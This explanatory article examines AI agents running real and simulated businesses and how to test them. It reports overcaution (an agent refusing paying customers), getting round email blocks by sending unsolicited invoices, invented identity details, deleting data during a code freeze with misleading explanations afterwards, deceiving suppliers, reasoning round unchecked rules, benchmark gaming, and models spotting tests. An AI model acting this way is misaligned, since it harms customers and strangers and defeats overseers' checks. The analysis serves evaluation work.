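It also paid $99.50 for a campaign with 50 testers and set it up to encourage them to buy the app. Here the subgoal had replaced the goal. The instruction was to grow the business, and the agent bought the appearance of growth instead. The cash balance fell by exactly $99.50 over the day. (The headline loss of $447 presumably includes the cost of running the model.)

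In the second trial, in August, Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents, all on different models, 72 hours to make as much money as it could. Together, the agents made 27,053 tool calls, sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. The only revenue was $5 that one agent paid to itself.

Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its time, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break, over half of its 72-hour trial. Sleeping can make sense while an agent waits for a reply, since every step costs money. But this agent had no customers and had other work to do, so the long pause looks like poor timing.

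The Qwen 3.8 agent mentioned earlier began sending invoices to strangers after email services blocked its messages. It had built a service that audits computer code and sent free reports to potential customers. When it reached the limit on its email account, it bought a subscription to another mail service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. It then noticed that Stripe, a payment company, emails invoices directly to customers, so it sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, to get round the limits.

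This agent adapted by finding a new tool every time, but it never reconsidered its plan to send unsolicited messages to people who had shown no interest. Its subgoal had become delivery, and sending invoices achieved that. An agent on Grok 4.5 did the same on a smaller scale, with $81 of invoices, after it had emailed hundreds of job seekers and received replies such as "stop spamming me".

### Signs in the records

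Most of these errors left signs in ordinary business records well before the money ran low. The checks below don't require reading the agent's reasoning.

| Sign | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate orders | Ten orders to one café supplier in 48 hours | Compare each order with stock, open orders and expected use |
| Missed deadlines | No staff on Andon Market's opening day | List dated tasks still undone a day ahead |
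| Long idle periods | An agent asleep for over 40 hours | Require each pause to name the event it is waiting for |
| Repeated failed approaches | Two blocked mail services, then invoices | Count failures per goal, across all tools |
| Broken commitments | An attendance policy nobody applied | Keep a list of promises and rules, and match new events to it |

Such checks can give early warning. Suppose Andon Market had an alarm that went off at an employee's third late arrival. An employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts (74%) would set it off around the fourth shift on average, about 19 shifts before the last. The alarm would only need to remind the agent of the policy, not dismiss anyone.

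Repeated failure is easy to miss if the software counts errors separately for each tool. The Qwen agent reached a limit on one mail service and was blocked on another, and neither event looks alarming alone. But both stopped it from reaching customers by email, so a rule that pauses the agent for review after two refusals in a row on the same goal would have stopped it before the first invoice.

A wrong subgoal is the hardest of the four mechanisms to detect, because the agent meets its deadlines, finishes its tasks and never repeats itself. The best sign is a lot of activity with little result, such as 2,797 emails and 11 visitors. The shop could compare the number of cases the refund agent closes with the number customers reopen. If both rise, the agent may be closing cases without resolving them.

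The shop can run most of these checks every night on its ledger, mailbox and case list, but they will raise false alarms. If the duplicate check wrongly flags 1% of the week's 2,000 requests, for example because a customer did return two identical lamps, an employee has 20 extra cases to review, which takes 40 minutes at two minutes each. The checks identify which cases to read, and the trace of each case then shows which mechanism caused the error.

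### What was not a planning error

None of these businesses made a profit, but planning errors explain only part of that. Zakavati's *Can AI run a café?* describes the café's neighbourhood as residential, and some early visitors to the café came out of curiosity. If Qahwa World's estimate is right, custom has fallen by at least 80% since the spring, and some of that fall would probably have happened under any manager once the novelty wore off. The missing sandwiches probably contributed too, but we can't tell from the sales figures how much of the fall each caused.

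Andon Market stands on an expensive shopping street, in a neighbourhood that an employee described as affluent to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), so location is a poor explanation for weak demand. The agent chose the stock and the prices, so the weak demand is partly a result of its decisions. But the founders left off the price tags so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and ask the agent what each item cost, which would hurt any store. The same employee told Axios that the store wasn't "pushing sales".

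The store's losses are also hard to interpret. Five months' rent at $7,500 comes to $37,500, nearly all of the $40,000 by which the balance had fallen in September. If the rent came out of that account, the agent's own decisions added little to the loss. But if Andon Labs and its backers paid the rent separately, as the employee told Axios, the $40,000 went on other things and the agent looks considerably worse.

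Missing or broken tools caused much of the trouble in Bottleneck Labs' first trial. The bank's card-issuing system was faulty, and the company admits it hadn't tested the system adequately. Websites that block automated visitors shut the agent out of the usual marketing channels. The computer also froze for three hours after the browser used up its memory. The agent never noticed the memory problem, but this was a failure to monitor its equipment, and a different plan would not have revealed the problem. The gap between software and the physical world is wider still in a café. A co-founder of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that there is "no API for a coffee maker", meaning no connection through which a program could operate one.

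Zero revenue in a three-day trial is weak evidence about planning. Even if the seven agents had built decent services that one visitor in twenty would buy, the chance of no sale from 11 visitors would be 0.95^11, or 57%. The trial shows that the agents failed to attract visitors, but with so few visitors we can learn almost nothing about whether their products were any good.

### What a comparison with human managers would need

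People also order too much bread, forget to fill shifts and put up with employees who are always late. To show that agents plan worse, a trial would need a comparison group of human managers with the same budget, lease, opening date, staff and rule against price tags. None of the trials included such a group, so Lukas Petersson's view that a human boss would have acted sooner is an informed guess. In the Fortune interview, a co-founder doubted that people would "do much better", apparently referring to running vending machines.

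One human-run café would not be enough, because two cafés with equally good managers can differ widely in profit. Planning errors are easier to compare than profits, since they occur more often and depend less on location. Suppose a human manager orders bread too late on 2% of days and an agent on 10%. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of days needed for each manager:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.02)²

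The formula gives a trial length of about 134 days, or four and a half months, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It treats the days as independent, so the trial would have to last longer if late orders come in clusters. The trial also compares only two managers, and supporting a claim about agents and people in general would require several of each.

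The comparison should also separate errors made by the manager from errors caused by the tools. A person who could see the store only through cameras and reach the staff only by message might also lose track of the toilet seat covers. If people did well under those limits and the agent didn't, the likely cause would be the agent's planning, but if both did badly, the likely cause would be the set-up.

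The operators would have to change one thing at a time to find out which mechanism matters most. In Project Vend, a shop run by an agent at Anthropic, business improved after the company changed the model, instructions and tools together, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Andon Labs could instead give the café's agent a reliable list of past orders and change nothing else. If the agent then stopped ordering surplus gloves but kept ordering canned tomatoes, lost memory would explain the gloves, and the tomatoes would need a different fix.

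## Recognising rigid and context-blind decisions

An agent with a perfect memory and good timing can still decide badly. At step 7 of a refund, when it has the facts and must choose whether to pay, it can make two opposite mistakes. It can give too much weight to a written rule, as with the torn shirt, or to the request in front of it, as with the thirty refunds to one address.

The rigid agent that refuses the torn shirt can cite the policy, and the context-blind agent that pays thirty times has a proper request behind every payment. A reviewer who reads the traces only to check that the agent followed its instructions will therefore pass both decisions. To spot the errors, the reviewer has to know what the policy is for and what a good employee would have looked at before paying.

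### Why curing one fault can cause the other

Suppose that every week 100 of the shop's customers ask for an exception they deserve, and another 100 ask for one they don't. A wrongly refused customer costs the shop $15 in future business, and a wrongly paid refund costs $40. An agent told never to make exceptions refuses all 200, which costs the shop $1,500 a week.

The owner reads the complaints and tells the agent to use its judgement. The agent now grants 85 of the deserved exceptions, but also 40 of the undeserved ones. Wrong decisions fall from 100 to 55, yet their cost rises to $1,825, made up of 15 wrong refusals at $15 each and 40 wrongly granted exceptions at $40 each.

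The new instruction made the agent more willing to pay without making it any better at telling the two groups apart. If q is the chance that a customer deserves the exception, refusing costs $15 × q on average and paying costs $40 × (1 − q). Paying is cheaper when

q > 40 / (40 + 15) = 73%

Telling an agent to be generous or strict shifts the threshold at which it pays, while better information improves its estimate of q. If the shop requires the agent to check a photo and the delivery record before granting any exception, and undeserved exceptions drop from 40 to 10, the weekly cost falls to $625.

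New rules can also make an agent rigid in new ways. After the thirty refunds to one address, the shop might forbid more than one refund per address per day. That would stop the fraud, but if two flatmates both reported broken lamps on the same day, the agent would refuse the second refund.

Two live trials from 2026 show agents at either end of this range. Bottleneck Labs told its seven agents to "make as much money as possible", and the one that spammed job seekers had collected about 780 of their email addresses from the forum Hacker News. Andon Labs gave its agents a short list of strict rules, and one agent turned customers away. The trials used different models, so the instructions may not have caused the difference.

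### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' trial, Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each managed five new businesses. The businesses opened on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 each, and ran for 77 hours. According to Faisal, the rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

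All fifteen businesses lost money. The sales and losses below come from Andon Labs, and the revenue from Faisal.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18–$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95–$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130–$311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. According to Faisal, it took the rule on delivery times too literally and refused people who were ready to pay, among them a Santa performer who was free before the 24-hour deadline. If that description is right, a literal reading doesn't explain the Santa case, because the booking would have complied with the rule as written. The rule was presumably meant to protect customers from waiting, and turning them away doesn't serve that purpose.

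Astra reportedly also refused to accept websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it asked for human help 21 times in a trial meant to run without any. These decisions are harder to call mistakes. Accepting terms binds a company to a contract, and many employees have no authority to do that either. An agent that asks before accepting a contract may be doing what its owner would want, even if the delay loses a day's sales.

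Neon, by contrast, was the most independent of the three and finished tasks that the others passed to a person. Faisal writes that it twice got through a sign-up form by inventing a date of birth, and that it promised customers things it did not yet have. An agent has no birthday, so the honest choices were to abandon the form or ask for a real person's details. Fable declined to enter a false date, calling it "a false statement about identity".

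The birth dates fit the definition of a context-blind decision. A company asks for a date of birth because it needs to know that an adult is responsible for the account, and Neon treated the question as just a field to fill in. A human assistant in a hurry might also make up a date, but would probably know that it was a lie.

### What ranking by profit rewards

A business that did nothing for the full 77 hours would have lost no money and beaten all 15 businesses in the trial. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, adds that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The conclusion was still correct for this trial, since everything the agents tried lost money.

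Astra placed first and Fable second, but Fable was much closer to a working business. Fable earned back 41 cents of every dollar it spent, while Neon earned back 9 cents and Astra nothing. Their spending, estimated by adding revenue to losses, was roughly $1,711 for Fable, $1,410 for Neon and $447 for Astra. All twelve sales came through Google ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same spending and prices, Fable would have taken in about $1,640 and nearly broken even, not counting the cost of making the extra goods.

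The order of the top two could also be luck, because five businesses per model are too few to average out a single bad one. Fable's funeral-programme business had the highest revenue of all fifteen, $338, but also the largest loss, $503. Without it, Fable's average loss would have been about $128.

Profit over three days also leaves out most of what an owner would want to know about an agent's judgement. An invented birth date may do no harm in 77 hours but lead to a business losing its account in the third month. The accounts also don't record customers the agent turned away. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it rated its agent on money saved, because an agent that refused everyone would score best. Rating it on customer satisfaction would favour one that paid everyone. The shop needs separate counts of deserved refunds refused and undeserved refunds paid.

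### The shop that could not say no

In Project Vend, an earlier trial by Anthropic and Andon Labs, the agent had trouble refusing anyone. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

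The agent lost money largely by agreeing to what customers asked for. Anthropic reports that when employees wanted tungsten cubes, the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss. Customers also persuaded it to issue discount codes and give some goods away. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. The discount therefore amounted to a price cut of almost 25%, and any item with a smaller margin would sell below cost. The agent agreed with the employee and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

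The agent also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to an employee refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and it kept the price after a customer pointed this out. This is a clear case of context-blindness, because no faulty instruction or rule kept the agent from taking the free drinks into account.

In the strangest episode, which lasted about a day, the agent claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This episode fits neither fault, and Anthropic does not know what triggered it.

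In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It added customer records, a browser, reminders and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks became rare. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs later told Fortune that the shop had done so well after six months that it "started to become a bit boring".

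The agent had become fairly dependable with customers who bargained in good faith, but it still handled odd requests poorly. A product engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent's manager, a second agent, drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts.

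Few people who run an office snack shop would know the law that made the contract illegal, so not knowing it is weak evidence of poor judgement. The better criticism is that the shop was about to bet on the price of a vegetable it did not sell. A competent employee might not have known the law either, but would have asked someone before agreeing to the contract.

The wage offer is a clearer failure. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, the agent asked that employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, which Anthropic says is well below California's legal minimum. Any shop manager would be expected to know that a minimum wage exists. The agent also had no authority to hire anyone.

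### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic had added the manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to make the shopkeeper stricter. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also reduce revenue. It denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total.

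Anthropic thinks the manager failed because both agents ran on the same model and so shared its weaknesses. This matters to any company that wants one agent to check another. If both agents would approve the onion contract, the second approval makes the company more confident without making the decision any safer. Before the refund shop lets a second agent approve payments, it should test that agent with planted bad refunds, including the kinds that the first agent tends to let through.

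Required checks worked better. Anthropic made the shopkeeper look up prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. The prices and waits it quoted then increased and became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes and concludes that "bureaucracy matters". The size of the gain is unknown because much else changed over the same months, and customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

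A plausible reason the check worked, though, is that it gave the agent a missing fact, the real cost, before the decision, as the photo and the delivery record did in the refund example. It did not tell the agent to be stricter or kinder. Nobody at Anthropic had thought of onions, and such a check helps only with facts that somebody thought of in advance.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break the shop. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The reporters had set out to exploit the agent, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in an ordinary week, though a shop on the open internet will also get some customers who try to exploit it.

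### Does training to be helpful explain it?

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems stem from training models to be helpful. An agent trained to please the person it is talking to would make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The discounts, free goods, wage and onion contract all gave that person something they had asked for or might enjoy.

In the first phase, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online. Supplying it would have pleased the customer and earned the shop up to $85, but the agent answered that it would keep the request in mind. Eagerness to please can't explain that answer or why Astra turned customers away.

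Three models from 2026 deceived their suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year on $500 of capital. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments as a written policy. Deceit did not seem to pay reliably, and it did not determine how the models ranked. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, but Opus 5.5 ended with $9,235, less than the older Opus 5.

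These results make it unlikely that a general softness explains how current agents behave in business. They don't refute Anthropic's explanation, because a model could learn to please customers and still cheat suppliers, and the suppliers in the simulation were not real.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether an agent underprices items because it is eager to please or because it hasn't researched them. Testers would have the agent price the same item in two settings, once with a customer pleading for a bargain and once from a stock list with no customer. Suppose it prices the item below cost in 30 of 100 runs with the customer. If it also does so in 28 of 100 runs from the list, the pleading has little effect, and the agent probably isn't checking costs. If it does so in only 5 of the list runs, social pressure is the more likely cause.

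Even if pressure had a clear effect, its cause would still be unknown. To show that training caused it, a developer would have to train two copies of the same base model, one in the usual way and one with rewards for sound business decisions, and run both in the same scaffold with the same customers. Anthropic suggests something like the second kind of training as a long-term remedy.

A simpler test for the onion contract is to ask the model directly whether American law allows onion futures. A correct answer would mean that the model had the fact but failed to apply it, so requiring a legal check before any new kind of contract might be enough. A wrong answer would mean that the agent needs to look the law up or ask a person.

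### The Replit deletion

In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. It also created thousands of fake users and then gave misleading explanations. This account comes from INFORMS's *Five Events That Made AI Agents Real* (2026), whose author works for a company that sells infrastructure for agents.

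This case is the reverse of the torn shirt. A code freeze is meant to hold even when a change looks like a good idea, so literal obedience was the right response. An agent that has learned to interpret rules by their purpose must also recognise rules that are meant to have no exceptions. The instruction should make such a rule easy to recognise. For example, "Do not change anything until Monday, whatever the reason" leaves less room for interpretation than "we are in a freeze".

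Whatever led the agent to delete the data, its judgement was not the only safeguard that failed. The agent also had the access it needed to delete the data. The freeze was evidently just an instruction, because a technically enforced freeze would have blocked the deletion and returned an error. How much data is permanently lost also depends on whether a recent backup exists, which has nothing to do with the agent.

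The same three-way division also applies to harm that involves no database. The Qwen 3.8 agent that sent invoices to strangers used an account that let it bill any address for any amount. Bottleneck Labs could void the invoices, but nobody can unsend the agents' emails.

| Case | Misjudgement | What let it take effect | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent | Deleted live data during a freeze | Power to delete without approval | A backup |
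| Qwen 3.8's invoices | Billed strangers for work it had not done | Power to invoice anyone | Voiding the invoices |
| The newsroom shop | Gave away its stock | Power to waive any price | Very little |
| Project Vend's wage offer | Offered illegal pay for a job it couldn't create | Nothing: it could not hire or pay | Not needed |

The wage offer shows how much the third column matters. The judgement was about as bad as the others, but Anthropic had given the shopkeeper no way to pay anyone without a person's help, so the offer had no practical effect.

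An investigator who doesn't separate the agent's error from the permissions that let it do damage will usually draw the wrong lesson. If the agent gets all the blame, the likely fix is a stricter instruction, which leaves the next agent still able to delete. Fixing only the permissions leaves an agent that ignores a freeze in control of everything it can still access. The INFORMS article lists what companies learned from the incident: test agents in a sandbox first, give their tools only the access they need, require approval for destructive operations, and keep records detailed enough to reconstruct events. These are precautions for when an agent's judgement is bad, and they do not improve that judgement.

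That assumption is reasonable for rare disasters, which a test of a few thousand runs will usually miss. Removing an agent's permission to delete, a limit that belongs with its staged release, removes the risk without any test.

The fake users and misleading explanations are a separate problem. Asking the agent is the quickest way to find out what happened after an incident, but Replit's agent gave answers that would have misled people. The shop should keep its logs where the agent can't write to them.

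### Test cases for both faults

Everyday misjudgements are common enough to test. To do so, the shop needs cases where following the rule is right, cases where it is wrong, and cases where the agent can't yet know which. These work best in sets where the cases differ by a single fact. Suppose the policy allows returns within 30 days of the order. On day 34, three customers send the same message, saying that they know they are late, have shopped there for years, and would like an exception.

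| Case | Delivery record | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| A rule with an obvious exception | Parcel arrived on day 33 | Accept the return |
| An exception to refuse | Parcel arrived on day 4 | Refuse politely |
| A missing fact | No delivery date | Ask when the parcel arrived |

In the first case the customer could not have met the deadline, so applying the rule serves no purpose. In the second the customer had almost four weeks, and years of loyalty don't justify an exception unless the policy gives loyal customers more time. A rigid agent refuses all three requests, an overly lenient one accepts them all, and an over-cautious one asks about each. Asking about each is no better, since the answer to two of them is already in the record.

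Each of these agents gets one case in three right, so they all have the same average score. The shop should give credit only when an agent gets all three right. If an agent ignores the delivery record and accepts, refuses or asks with probabilities a, b and c, its chance of passing a set is a × b × c, which can't exceed (1/3)³, or 3.7%, so an agent that passes most of the sets must be using the record.

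The shop should first give the cases to several employees and drop any on which they disagree, because a contested case measures whether the agent shares the tester's opinion. In the experiment by DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, more than a quarter of people would not have taken back even the torn shirt. If the agent passes all of 100 different sets, which take 300 runs, the upper bound on the share of sets it fails is about 3%.

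An agent may make a context-blind decision because it didn't look for the decisive fact or because it gave that fact no weight. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment on how readily agents complete an online purchase when the page hides the deal's illicit context. The refund shop could run a similar test with the thirty requests from one address. In one version, the latest request comes with a note that 29 others have arrived in the past hour. In the other, the agent would have to search the ledger to find this out. An agent that pays only in the second version isn't checking the ledger, and requiring a search before payment should fix that. An agent that pays in both has seen the fact and given it no weight, so requiring a search won't help.

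In their simulation, where businesses often went bankrupt, Hollbeck and colleagues also found that the pressure to recover losses could affect which tools the agents used and how often. A test customer whose agent has no targets to meet may therefore get a better decision than a real customer at the end of a bad month. If the shop plans to show its agent a refund budget in live operation, it should run the same sets with the budget nearly spent.

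The test cases also have to look like ordinary work. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled the paper that describes it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount. Its suspicion was partly correct, because the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. But if an agent refuses a pleading customer because it suspects a test, it might not refuse a real one. The shop can lower this risk by building its test sets from real messages, including their spelling mistakes, and scattering them among hundreds of routine requests.

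## Checking what the sandbox leaves out

A realistic test needs more than realistic requests, because the refund agent also depends on tools, records, other people's work and a grader, all of which a sandbox simplifies. For each simplification, the shop can ask how live operation differs, how that difference would change the agent's behaviour, and how to reproduce it in a test.

### Tools and data

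Sandbox tools normally return either a correct answer or an error message, but a live tool can also return a wrong answer that looks correct. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The search term "vp" found 28,417 people, while "vice_president" found none because the database didn't recognise that term. When they wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the server ignored the size and returned 160,884 people. None of these searches produced an error message.

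The team then sent faulty values to services from 27 vendors. When a service's formal description specified the permitted values in a form software could check, all 111 faulty values produced errors. When only the explanatory text mentioned the permitted values, 44 of 61 faulty values failed without an error.

Agents rarely noticed the problem. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent told the user that nothing existed 41% of the time and made up a figure 12% of the time. In 11 of those runs, it first tried another term but never found one that worked. The team is affiliated with Monid, the platform that connected the agents to the vendors, and tested only cheap, read-only services, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

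At step 6 the refund agent searches the ledger for an earlier refund. If the ledger lists refunds as "credit" and the agent searches for "refund", it finds nothing and pays a second time. A language model that invents tool results from the documentation won't reproduce this error, because the documentation doesn't mention that label.

The shop can find such faults by running each search three times on the real ledger with read-only access, once with a correct term, once with a plausible wrong term, and once with no term. The tool is failing silently if the wrong term returns nothing or returns the same records as the search with no term. The shop can fix this by listing the permitted terms in the tool's formal description. In one of the team's experiments, this cut failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

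Timeouts are also more dangerous in live operation. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes 22 kinds of fault from bug reports and earlier studies. In some of its tests, the agent's first tool call fails, and an agent that tries again with the right tool gets full credit. Rewarding a retry is sensible for a lookup, but a live payment can go through before the timeout, and a second attempt then pays the customer twice. The shop's mock payment tool should therefore sometimes record the payment and still report a timeout. The agent passes if it checks the ledger before trying again.

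Typing errors and rewording reduced the accuracy of the 21 models in that study by less than 5%, failed first calls by about 30%, and misleading tool names and descriptions by about 40%. Most of the models were small, so the losses may be lower for the model the shop uses. Still, a live system may contain old and new versions of the same tool with confusingly similar names, while a sandbox often has only the tools the agent needs, so the shop should test its agent with the full list of live tools.

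Sandbox records tend to agree with each other. Nubank's simulator, for instance, is designed to keep its invented answers consistent. In live operation, the carrier may list a parcel as delivered while the warehouse lists it as back on the shelf, and the agent may rely on whichever record it reads first. To test for this, the shop can take ordinary orders, alter one of the two records, and count how often the agent notices the conflict.

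A sandbox also gives the agent access to every site it needs, while live websites may block it. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found that websites could identify every web agent it tested, though they didn't block them all. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), Amazon and other common sites now sometimes show agents CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. Some evaluations count a blocked run as a failure and others don't report it, so their success rates are hard to compare. For a customer waiting for a refund, a blocked lookup is a failure even if the agent isn't at fault, so if the agent reads delivery records on the carrier's website, the shop has to test that step on the real site.

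### Simulated and human customers

The most direct way to check a simulated customer is to replace it with a person and change nothing else. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues did this for all 165 τ-bench tasks. They recruited 451 people and had three of them try each task with an agent running on GPT-5.2. They then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent and tasks.

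The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Tests with most of the general-purpose models produced higher scores, up to 77.8%. At the shop, a gap of 14.2 points would amount to 284 requests a week, but 77.8% was the highest of many results and the typical gap was smaller.

The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote as a simulated customer, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. Simulators also tended to give a full name, email address and order number at once, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. When annoyed, people were more likely than simulators to make accusations.

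Whether a customer gives details early matters because some agents make up plausible details when they are missing, as in Roig's traces. A refund agent that does this could do well with a simulated customer who gives the order number in the first message, but choose the wrong order for a real customer who doesn't.

Similar average scores can hide large errors in both directions, as in the four-country experiment mentioned earlier. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those a GPT-4o agent had failed in all five simulated runs to those it had solved in all five. The simulated average was 50% by design, and the average with people in the United States was 45.2%. But with those people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved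 in three of the five simulated runs.

Luck may explain part of the first difference. An agent that occasionally succeeds at a task can still fail it five times in a row, so tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times will tend to go better on the next try with any customer. Luck is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged about 68% over all 115 retail tasks, and luck would have pulled its score up towards that average.

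Success also varied between groups of customers. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. A sandbox that simulates only one kind of customer can't reveal these differences.

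It is hard to fix a simulator by instructing it to act more like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this with one model on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The team recommends using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people carry out a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

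The people in both studies were playing a role with no money of their own at stake, so they had little reason to lie. The shop therefore has to write lies into the test itself. For example, it can tell a simulated customer that the parcel arrived, instruct it to claim that it didn't, and count how often the agent checks the delivery record before it pays.

### Time and consequences

Most sandboxes reset after every run. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist that calls for test builders to clear all leftovers from the previous task and freeze the environment. Resetting keeps tasks independent, but it also erases mistakes that would cause trouble later in live operation.

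Suppose a shop's agent does 2,000 runs a week, and one in 200 leaves a wrong note in a customer's record. That makes ten wrong notes a week. If a fifth of those customers later make one more claim, and the note misleads the agent each time, the agent will eventually make two extra wrong decisions a week. A sandbox that resets between runs would not show these extra errors.

Long histories can also make a task harder. Albayaydh and colleagues cite tests in which web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history of interactions. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. The refund agent would face a similar problem with a customer who has already written twenty times about one order.

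To test for both effects, the shop can run four weeks of requests on one copy of its database without resetting it, and compare the last week's success rate with the first week's. It should then repeat the test with the weeks in reverse order, in case the later requests were harder.

Some consequences appear only after a run has ended. A bank may reject a transfer three days after the agent makes it, or a parcel that the customer reported lost may turn up. The sandbox needs a clock that triggers such events days later, so testers can see whether the agent reopens the case.

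In a sandbox, usually nobody but the agent changes the ledger. In live operation, an employee may refund an order over the phone after the agent has checked for earlier refunds at step 6 but before it pays at step 9. The shop can insert such a refund during a test and count the double payments. The remedy is a payment tool that blocks a second refund for the same item, because better judgement won't help an agent that already checked at the right time.

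Testers can undo any mistake in a sandbox, so they can easily forget which ones would be permanent in live operation. The shop should mark each of the agent's tools as reversible or irreversible and count wrong uses of the irreversible ones separately. Otherwise, a wrong note in a record and a payment to the wrong person each count as one failed run, even though the shop can correct the note but can't undo the payment.

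### What graders miss

An automatic grader can pass an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty replies passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than a GPT-4o agent did. Some of those tasks involve impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, so the grader counts an unchanged database as success.

The shop's ledger check has the same weakness. If 30% of its test requests deserve a refusal, an agent that never replies scores 30%. Before testing a real agent, the shop should run two dummy agents through the grader, one that does nothing and one that pays everyone in full. It should also require a message giving the correct reason for each refusal.

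Graders are also open to deliberate cheating. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built to exploit weaknesses in eight well-known benchmarks. The agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task. Because the team designed it to cheat, its scores aren't evidence that ordinary agents do the same, but they show that a high score alone doesn't prove an agent did the work.

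Ordinary models sometimes exploit what a grader leaves unchecked. Anthropic searched training episodes for cases where Claude Mythos 5 recognised a constraint and argued its way round it, and flagged roughly 2% to 3% of the episodes. In 42% of those flagged, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check the rule it was breaking. The shop's grader should therefore look in the trace for required steps, such as the identity check.

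An agent may pass a test legitimately and still leave the customer dissatisfied. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people considered 33% of the conversations with a passing grade to be failures or only partial successes. They considered 71% of those with a failing grade to be successes. Both the people and the grader can be wrong. A customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids will probably call the conversation a success, and some of the τ-bench answer keys were wrong.

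The disagreements can reveal requirements that nobody wrote down. If a customer got the right refund but rated the conversation a failure, the agent may have asked six unnecessary questions or never said when the money would arrive. The shop can add these requirements to the grader as it finds them.

### When the agent suspects a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked twelve models to tell them apart. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5.

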